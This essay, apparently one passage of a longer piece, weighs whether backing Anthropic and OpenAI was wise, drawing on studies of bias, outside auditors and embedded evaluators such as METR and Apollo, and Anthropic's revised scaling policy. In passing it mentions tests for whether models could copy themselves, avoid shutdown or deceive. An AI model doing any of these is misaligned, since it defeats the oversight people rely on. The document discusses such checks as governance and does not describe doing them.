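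Even if those researchers are right, Anthropic may not be reckless, and backing it may not have been a mistake. If one company is ahead, it may be the most likely to build the first uncontrollable system, however careful it is. The case for backing Anthropic depends on whether the total danger would be lower without it. But Adler's remark does weaken the older argument that it was safer for people who worry about AI to be in the lead.

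On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had written when he resigned in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. His change of mind fits the charge of bias least of all, because he spoke before his Anthropic shares vested and while he still had shares in OpenAI. He did not change his mind especially quickly, though, since he had spent three years doing the work he now condemns.

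The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, in effect accused Anthropic's leaders of motivated reasoning when he spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

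The statement is weak evidence of whether the community's backers have changed their minds, because most of the signatories are not known for having supported Anthropic. They included a co-founder of the competing lab xAI, a leader of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some of them dislike Anthropic for opposite reasons, so their agreement shows how unpopular the company has become in very different circles.

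### Reasons for still defending Anthropic

Anthropic's spokesperson answered the critics in Nolan's article by saying that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety". The company means that if it is both careful and commercially successful, competitors will have to become more careful too. Dario Amodei said at the Nasdaq that AI would go far better if people were "obsessed with safety", and that Anthropic had been from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

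Some evidence supports the race to the top. Anthropic published the first safety policy of its kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government had also asked leading labs for such policies before its 2023 AI summit, though Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to British officials.

Amodei's response to Coxon was more surprising, because he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and then published a plan to keep building. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concluded from this that their disagreement had never been about the facts. That is mostly right about the danger of the technology. But Amodei and Coxon may still disagree about what the other labs would do if Anthropic stopped, a factual question that is harder to settle by observation. Someone who thinks those labs would carry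 on just as fast, with less care, can accept nearly everything Coxon said about the risk and still keep building.

Defenders use this argument about the alternatives most, and it has changed less than the argument about staying behind the frontier. The Anthropic employee who answered the critic in 2025 said that most people he talked to thought the situation would be worse without the company. He said these included people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders are among the best-known pessimists about AI. One of its staff asked him to say "some" employees, because they disagree among themselves. Praise from committed pessimists would be strong evidence, but this praise is second-hand, reported by an Anthropic employee.

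An OpenAI employee was happy that Anthropic existed for a different reason: he did not want any company, including his own, to have a monopoly. He accepted that competition could tempt labs to cut corners, but thought it also produced a wider range of ideas and some cooperation on safety. His testimony deserves more weight than an Anthropic employee's because he was praising a competitor. But he was not completely disinterested, since a judgment that frontier labs do more harm than good would apply to his employer too.

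In October 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) defended Anthropic only partly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credited the company with taking bold stands that required large sacrifices, and with a fairly strong safety culture that he still thought inadequate. He argued that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Opinions of Anthropic therefore depend on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic may manage it if the task mainly needs competent people who care, but he thought the outlook was grim for everyone if it needs much more.

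Mowshowitz's distinction explains much of the disagreement without any appeal to bias. Two people can agree about every promise Anthropic has kept or broken and still reach opposite verdicts, because one thinks a careful company can solve the problem and the other does not. However, wishful thinking can influence that estimate as easily as any other, and an employee would much prefer to believe that her company can solve the problem.

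Newspaper coverage also makes it seem that more backers have changed their minds than really have. Newspapers report on an investor who attacks the company he helped to start, but rarely on one who approved of it in 2021 and still does. Contented backers also have little reason to write essays, so the defenders who speak up are mostly employees and founders, whose praise is the least informative.

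### Hindsight and the rewards of having been right

Critics who look back at the support for the labs know what happened next, which the backers did not. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know what it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended, giving different people different endings. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than other people did, even when asked to ignore it.

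One reader who praised the 2025 post on Anthropic's trustworthiness wrote that the company's betrayal should have been among the least surprising events in the tech industry. He thought almost anyone would give up their principles for billions of dollars. But he also wrote that OpenAI and then Anthropic had fooled the community, which would be odd if the outcome had been so easy to predict. Another reader replied that most people would not give up their principles for money. If the second reader is right, backing a lab was not bound to end badly, and the lesson is to get better at spotting the few people who would.

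Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, in five studies in 1988. They gave people descriptions of decisions about medical treatment and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known at the time. When the result was good, people thought better of the reasoning and were more willing to let the decision-maker decide for them in future. The result affected their ratings even though they said, when asked, that it should not.

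In the gambles, people also rated a person's reasoning more highly when the option the person had turned down would have gone badly. This is a particular problem for judging the labs' backers, because critics and backers have very different views of what would have happened without Anthropic.

Outcome bias can also favour Anthropic's early supporters. Anthropic has become one of the most valuable companies in the world, and some people will take that as proof that its supporters were wise. But the community cares about whether advanced AI turns out safe, and that is not yet known. If it does, many people will call the decision to back Anthropic brilliant, even if it was reckless and merely lucky.

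Hindsight affects some criticisms of Anthropic's founders more than others. The critic from AI Safety Camp asked what would have happened if the founders had reacted with horror to GPT-1 and tried to stop anyone from scaling it up. But GPT-1 attracted hardly any attention, and in 2019 many of OpenAI's own researchers doubted that a much bigger model would work. That helps to excuse an outside funder who failed to foresee the race, but it excuses Amodei's group less, because they expected scaling to work and had already warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous.

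Critics are rewarded for having been right, just as backers are. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts within two days of his resignation. Nothing suggests that he resigned for the attention, and he could not have known how much he would get. But the next researcher who considers resigning will know how much attention he got, and so will anyone tempted to remember having had doubts all along.

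Written warnings from before the outcome, such as Hoffman's 2017 essays, are better evidence than these memories. But people made many different predictions about these companies, and the ones that came true are the easiest to remember. A fair test of Hoffman's foresight would count his mistaken guess about OpenAI's research as well as his justified worry about Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

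## Adversarial reviews and outside assessors

Replacing the labs' backers with their critics as judges, or the reverse, would only exchange one bias for another, because the critics know how things turned out and the backers have reasons to like the outcome. Two other remedies, adversarial reviews and outside assessors, have some evidence behind them. In an adversarial review, people look for flaws in a judgment, either because someone asked them to or because they already disagree with it. An outside assessor has no stake in the answer and is neither chosen nor paid by the people under review.

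### Arguing against yourself

The easiest adversarial review is one that people do on their own reasoning. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) attributed several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. One of their two experiments repeated the death-penalty study and found that imagining the opposite result made people judge the evidence evenly. The other was about first impressions. People who want to know whether a stranger is outgoing tend to ask about parties, which nearly everybody has enjoyed at some point, so the answers can make even a shy person seem outgoing. People asked more balanced questions when the researchers drew their attention to the possibility that the stranger was shy. In both experiments, considering the opposite worked better than being told to be fair.

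A backer of OpenAI could try the same thing. If a colleague assured her that Karnofsky's board seat had achieved nothing, but that the details were confidential, she would probably want more evidence. She can then ask herself whether she wanted as much evidence when someone assured her that it had achieved a lot.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried a similar remedy on pairs of people bargaining over a lawsuit. They told some pairs that bargainers tend to see a case in their own favour, then had each person list the weaknesses of their own side. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who got no such help. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of what a judge would award was also smaller, at about $4,700 compared with about $21,800.

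Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* describes two other remedies that sound just as sensible but did not work. Telling people about the bias, without asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case, made no difference to how often they settled. Having them write the best essay they could for the other side didn't help either, and may have pushed the two sides slightly further apart. This is awkward for the AI safety community, which prides itself on stating opponents' views well. A defender of Anthropic can summarize the case against the company very well without looking for the weak points in her own case.

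The lawsuit experiment measured whether people's views moved closer together, which is useful in a negotiation but doesn't show that those views became more accurate. It also took place in one afternoon, and the researchers assigned the sides. People who have defended a lab for years may list only the weaknesses they have already learned to answer.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

An organisation can also ask someone else to argue against it. A devil's advocate argues for an assigned view, whether or not she holds it. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared several versions of this role with a person who really disagreed. People who faced the real dissenter came up with more original ideas about the case they were discussing. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

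A role-player gives you less reason to think than a real dissenter does, because you can't change her mind and needn't wonder what she knows that you don't. After listening to her, you may also feel that you have considered the other side. But Nemeth's group counted and sorted people's thoughts, so their results show that real dissent makes people think more widely, which doesn't always lead to better decisions.

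In 2022 effective altruists held a contest with cash prizes for the best critiques of their movement. Some entrants had disagreed with it for years, and others presumably went looking for something to disagree with. One member, reading a popular critique on a forum, felt a strong urge to upvote anything critical. He thought this came partly from pride in belonging to a group that criticises itself, and he wondered whether readers would have been as kind to a polemic from a hostile stranger. If he is right, the movement's openness to criticism may do less good than it seems to, because the criticism that wins approval comes from people who have already said they agree with the movement about everything else.

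Hoffman's 2017 essays against the grant to OpenAI were genuine dissent. Open Philanthropy could have paid him, or someone else who thought the grant was a mistake, to read the internal case for it and write a reply before it decided. But a funder can choose a mild dissenter, and a dissenter who hopes for more work may soften their criticism.

### How little debate moved people on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has tested what happens when people who really disagree examine each other's arguments at length. Tetlock, whose murder-trial experiment came up earlier, is one of its leaders. In 2023 the institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records. For eight weeks the participants read, debated, and searched for future events that would change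 their minds. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together on a test that both sides accept.

At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

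The two sides differed mainly in their broader expectations about how the world changes, such as how quickly a new technology can upset everything and how well people respond when it starts to. They don't seem to have misunderstood each other. Their search for an event that would settle the disagreement was also disappointing. One of the most useful questions they found was whether a group like METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, would report by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

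It seems more likely that the available evidence was too weak to change the participants' minds than that they were stubborn. The sceptics had no labs to defend, and most had built their reputations on changing their forecasts when the evidence changed. AI has advanced a lot since the spring of 2023, and the same people might give quite different forecasts today. Still, two months of discussion between Anthropic's defenders and critics should clarify their disagreement over whether the company is net positive, but probably wouldn't settle it.

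### The auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on outside assessors involved pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013.

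The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some of these factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors wrote down whatever their customers needed. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

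Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund or the re-checks. The old system was also mostly corrupt, which is a different problem from motivated reasoning, because an auditor who measures 200 and writes 140 knows the number is false. But an honest auditor who depends on a factory for next year's income has a reason to hope for a low reading, and the new system would remove that reason too.

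The re-checks are harder to copy because a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney, but not what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had not given OpenAI $30 million.

### Reviews that the community has commissioned

Open Philanthropy has paid for adversarial reviews of its research. In 2021, Carlsmith wrote a report there on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and at first put the chance at about 5% by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and others to review the report, then published their comments and estimates. The estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, by Soares. Publishing such different estimates suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't only looking for reassurance.

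The reviewers were real dissenters, so on Nemeth's evidence they should have done more good than a colleague playing devil's advocate. But Open Philanthropy chose them, so they were not strictly outside assessors. They also reviewed a public argument. Having a grant reviewed is much more uncomfortable, because some of the evidence is in private emails and the conclusion may embarrass a named person.

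The collapse of FTX led to something closer to an outside investigation. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to look into its relationship with Bankman-Fried. In December 2023 the charity announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The charity summarized the findings briefly but did not publish the report.

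Mintz answered a mainly legal question, but many effective altruists wanted to know whether their leaders should have trusted Bankman-Fried as much as they did and why they had ignored warnings about him. The answer could be damning even if nobody had known about a crime. A charity facing lawsuits had good reasons to stick to the legal question and keep the details private, but its members learned little about their own judgment. The client also chose and paid the investigators, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, though a law firm risks more than a pollution auditor if someone later shows that it missed something.

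### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Much closer scrutiny of the labs began in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

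Inside access matters because a lot can go wrong before a company finishes a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside groups used to test mostly the final version, shortly before release. Testers who start that late cannot see what earlier versions did inside the company, or whether its monitoring covers everywhere it uses them.

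METR has published conclusions that Anthropic probably would have preferred to avoid. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

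METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same month, shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers would especially want to see it for themselves.

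A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers (White 2026). Anthropic would not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The safety reason may well be sincere, since anyone who fears faster AI research has good reason not to publish a method for it. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so Anthropic would want it whether or not the danger was real. A second evaluator could read the hidden evidence under the same promise of confidentiality and say publicly whether METR had interpreted it fairly. This would be the closest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat, and it would reveal no trade secrets.

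OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are tighter. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see. Transluce has only six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

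Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the evaluators good choices but complained that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. According to Apollo's account of the rules, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. That right is useful, but an employee with a serious worry may not want Apollo to ask OpenAI to confirm it.

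By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo deserves credit for saying this during the pilot. Researchers from the group Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

### Who chooses and who pays

None of these groups fully meets the definition of an outside assessor, because the labs chose them and can stop inviting them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past assessments and whether the company took part in each. Every listed assessment of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership. The ones done without the company's involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR needs the owner's cooperation to examine a closed model properly.

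METR has been strictest about money. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it took no donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it usually refused more than this in practice. Its website now gives a simpler and broader rule, that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though the companies give it a lot of free access to their models.

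The rule as stated on that page mentions employees but not investors. METR's list of supporters includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn. He led Anthropic's first funding round, so one of the company's evaluators is probably funded in part by an early investor. Tallinn has called for AI training to stop, so it would be odd to suspect him of trying to buy Anthropic favorable treatment. But the connection shows how hard it is to fund this work without money from the labs' early backers.

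Transluce chose to accept donations from AI company employees and publish the amounts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. The policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's systems. Publishing the figures lets readers allow for possible bias, but someone reading a harsh Transluce report on OpenAI will have to remember that staff at OpenAI's main competitor supplied nearly a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue. Goodfire's position is stranger because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

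Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for paying for independent evaluation. A pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat suggests one, in which all the companies pay into a fund and a third party assigns the evaluators.

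Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR's donation rule misses the bigger problem of friendships with lab staff. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compared this with accounting, where nobody could audit a firm run by people they had lived with or dated. He also thought that about 35 people could not oversee a company with thousands of employees, and that free use of the models was worth millions of dollars and should count as payment.

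Gyges's criticism of METR's size and lack of legal power is hard to answer. His claim that METR is therefore no check at all goes too far, given the conclusions about Anthropic it had published in May and those it has published since. Friends can be candid with each other, and METR's staff would damage their reputations if they missed something large. Still, the studies of peer review suggest that friends unintentionally judge each other's work a little too kindly, and published criticism doesn't show how much harsher a stranger would have been. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. That would be cheap, and METR should probably do it.

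### Good conduct and a wise investment

Even a perfect evaluator inside Anthropic could establish only whether the company's practices are safe. The community is divided over whether people were right to back the company when it was starting, which may depend on whether it displaced a better one.

Anthropic's results on these assessments can't settle whether the company was worth backing, but some of the evaluators' findings are relevant. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of 2024 and most of 2025, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed. This is relevant to estimating how much Anthropic has sped up the race. But METR did not estimate how fast the other labs would be moving if Anthropic had never existed, and nobody had asked it to.

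Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged an argument about AI, Mintz investigated whether people knew of a fraud, and the evaluators inside the labs are examining models and safeguards. An assessor could still ask directly whether backing a lab was wise. The 2017 grant to OpenAI is the easiest place to start because it had a clear date, a published rationale and a known amount, and Karnofsky has left the board.

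### A review of the 2017 grant

The review should assess separately whether the grant was reasonable given what Open Philanthropy knew in March 2017 and what effects the grant and the board seat had.

If Coefficient Giving picks the reviewers, critics will not believe a favourable report, and if the critics pick them, Coefficient Giving has little reason to cooperate. Each side could instead propose ten people and strike out any of the other side's names that it cannot accept. A third party would then draw five of the remaining names at random. Candidates should not own shares in a lab, have worked for one, or have received money from Coefficient Giving in the past five years, and the five chosen should agree not to accept money from it for several years afterwards. These rules would exclude most people in AI safety. Suitable reviewers might include a historian of technology, an economist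 who studies how start-ups raise money, and someone who has evaluated large grants for a foundation unconnected to AI.

Coefficient Giving is the obvious source of funding for the review, since it has the money and the most to learn. It should pay the full amount in advance to a university or another institution that neither side controls, with no right to take it back. The reviewers would get a fixed fee whatever they concluded. A $500,000 review would cost less than 2% of the grant.

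The reviewers would need access to the internal case for the grant, the messages from 2016 and 2017 that Moskovitz looked back at, and any notes Karnofsky kept as a director. An Open Philanthropy employee once wrote on a forum that its staff made many cost-effectiveness estimates internally, so there may be some from that time. The most valuable documents are OpenAI's board minutes from 2017 to 2021, which OpenAI could refuse to release. If it does, the reviewers should say so, as METR did about the redactions, and explain which conclusions the refusal weakened. Coefficient Giving can help by releasing its own people from any confidentiality agreements it can waive.

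The reviewers will all know what became of OpenAI, so they can't avoid hindsight bias completely. They can reduce it by answering the question about 2017 from documents written before the grant, which would show which objections people raised at the time, who answered them and how well. An objection that first appears after ChatGPT should count for less.

Before the reviewers start, each side should write down the weakest points in its own case, since that is the exercise that worked on the litigants. Karnofsky might list the decisions at OpenAI that he tried and failed to change. Hoffman might explain what he would have expected to see if Open Philanthropy's endorsement had made no difference.

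The reviewers should publish all their conclusions, along with their names, their ties to anyone involved and a list of what they could not see. Reviewers who disagree should publish a dissent instead of agreeing on softer wording. Coefficient Giving could correct factual errors and remove private details about junior staff, but it should put its other objections in a separate reply.

Finally, a second, smaller team should try to reproduce a few of the main conclusions from the same documents. If one team thinks the grant probably delayed OpenAI's turn to investors and the other thinks it probably sped it up, readers will know not to rely on either conclusion.

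A review of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI might well establish what Holden Karnofsky proposed on OpenAI's board and what the company did about it, but it would not show whether the grant sped up AI by three months or slowed it by two.

### Whether outsiders can judge it

Some will object that outside assessors don't know enough. AI safety is a small field, and someone who starts a review without knowing what alignment means may still miss important issues weeks later. Open Philanthropy has defended its staff's close ties to the organisations it funds on similar grounds, saying that the ties provide useful context.

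Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but they can supply this knowledge as witnesses and let other people judge. In court, a judge who has never performed an operation can decide a case about a surgeon by listening to other surgeons, including some who disagree with each other. The embedded evaluators are evidence that this works in AI too, because METR learned things about Anthropic through its access that it could not have learned from outside. The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure smoke under the old system, but they lacked a reason to report it correctly.

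The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's board than to the grant decision, because tone and trust matter in a boardroom and minutes don't record them. A reviewer trying to learn why Altman ignored a proposal will depend on the memories of people with something to defend. She can interview directors who opposed each other and see where their accounts agree, but she won't be able to establish everything that happened.

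Other people object, correctly, that nobody is neutral about AI. An economist may admire fast-growing companies, and a historian may be tired of predictions of doom. This is one reason to have five reviewers with different leanings, rather than a panel whose members might all lean the same way for the same reason, such as Karnofsky's former colleagues.

Assessors who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on part of the assessment. Suppose the grant increased the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of its previous level, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Someone who puts the previous risk at 20% would attribute about 1.6 million expected deaths to the grant, while someone who puts it at 0.12% would attribute about 9,600. They would disagree about how bad the grant was, but could still agree that it increased the risk, because that depends on how it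 affected OpenAI and not on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

They may start to disagree when they add up the benefits. If faster AI also means earlier medicines, the second reviewer could easily decide that these outweigh 9,600 deaths, while the first would need a very large number of cures to agree. The reviewers should therefore report what they think the grant changed and show how the overall verdict depends on the level of danger a reader assumes. A reader who puts the danger at 5% could then work out her own answer without relying on the panel's estimate of the danger.

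## Criteria written in advance for changing course

A panel reviewing Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI would have to work out, nine years later, what the funder would have counted as failure at the time. Backers can spare future reviewers this work by publishing dated criteria in advance that state which observations would lead them to change course.

Suppose a couple move from a city to a village and agree to go back if, by next June, they have not made two friends they would invite to dinner. Without the agreement, they might reach June knowing nobody and decide that they had really come for the walks. The walks may be a good reason to stay. But if the walks had been dull and the neighbours friendly, they would probably have said they had come for the neighbours. With the agreement, they can still stay, but they will notice that their reason for staying has changed.

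People who choose a measure of success after seeing the results can make almost any decision look good. Suppose a backer could judge her support for a lab by five independent measures, such as how many safety papers it publishes or whether competitors copy its policies. Each has a 20% chance of looking good even if her support achieved nothing. Naming one measure beforehand would give her a 20% chance of being wrongly reassured, but picking the best-looking one afterwards would raise that to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. She may do this honestly, because the measure that came out well may seem the natural one to use.

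A criterion links an observation to an action, whereas a forecast is only what somebody expects. The couple could forecast a 70% chance of making two friends without having decided what to do if they don't. A criterion also differs from a binding promise, because the couple can still do something else if they admit that they are departing from what they wrote. If they had signed a contract to leave their cottage on 30 June, the landlord could hold them to it even if they had made ten friends by then.

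A biased supporter of a lab can still write criteria that the lab is certain to pass. But she has to publish them before she knows which measures will favor the lab, and readers who think the criteria are too easy can object while there is still time to change them.

### Evidence from heart trials and psychology

Medical researchers have tried something similar on a large scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Before publishing, researchers had entered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones in a public registry, which required them to declare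 the main outcome in advance.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, not far below the 57% that did in the earlier period.

This fits the idea that registration stopped people from shifting their standards, but Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show what caused the change. They checked whether later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives and found that about the same share used placebos in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. About half of the later trials also received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers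 can only have registered them partway through.

In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues made a similar comparison in psychology, between ordinary papers and registered reports, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees in principle to publish the results, whatever they are. The registered reports supported the researchers' first hypothesis much less often. Again, bias may not be the whole explanation. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are unsure about, and the journal's agreement also prevents editors from rejecting dull results.

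Neither comparison can separate motivated reasoning from deliberate cherry-picking, but researchers explain away disappointing results in ways that resemble arguments about the labs. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* describes researchers who find that a programme had no effect, then predict that the benefits will appear later or search for a subgroup that did benefit. It treats these as understandable responses to the pressures on researchers, not as signs of bad faith. Similarly, a lab's backer may say that her influence on it will prove useful when AI becomes really dangerous, or that its safety team did well even if the rest of the company did not. She may be right, but she should have said beforehand that this was what she hoped for.

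### Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions

When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it listed three questions to ask later. The first was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. The second was whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups. The third was how closely Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a fuller one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant.

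These were sensible questions, but hardly any answer would clearly have counted as failure. Even a disastrous partnership would have changed Open Philanthropy's thinking. If OpenAI was still a leading lab, that could have been a reason either to stay close to it or to stop strengthening it. The question about agreement was the closest to a real test, because the case for the grant relied on shared values. But Open Philanthropy had also written that future disagreements would not surprise it, so it could easily have dismissed one as expected.

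The test for renewal was also loose. Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. OpenAI could have passed while doing harm, as long as it seemed to be improving.

Open Philanthropy set no threshold for any of the questions. It would judge the answers itself, though its executive director sat on OpenAI's board, and the only decision it tied to them was whether to give more money. The plan did not say what would lead Karnofsky to resign or Open Philanthropy to withdraw its praise of OpenAI's leaders. It also did not say whether Open Philanthropy would publish its reviews.

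Open Philanthropy had a reason to keep its options open, because it found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead and wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to respond to events. But the grant lasted only three years. Open Philanthropy could have written that by March 2020 it expected to be able to name three decisions OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky, and that he would leave the board if it couldn't. If the details were confidential, a trusted outsider could have confirmed the number. That would have been much better evidence than the later assurances that he had achieved things nobody could describe.

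### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came much closer to proper criteria. From September 2023, it set out the safeguards a model would need if it had certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

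Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

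Anthropic's policy was less binding than this suggests. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

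On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report on its models every three to six months.

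Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

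Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued that the old rules were distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk. They would have required the company to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not capable enough, or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

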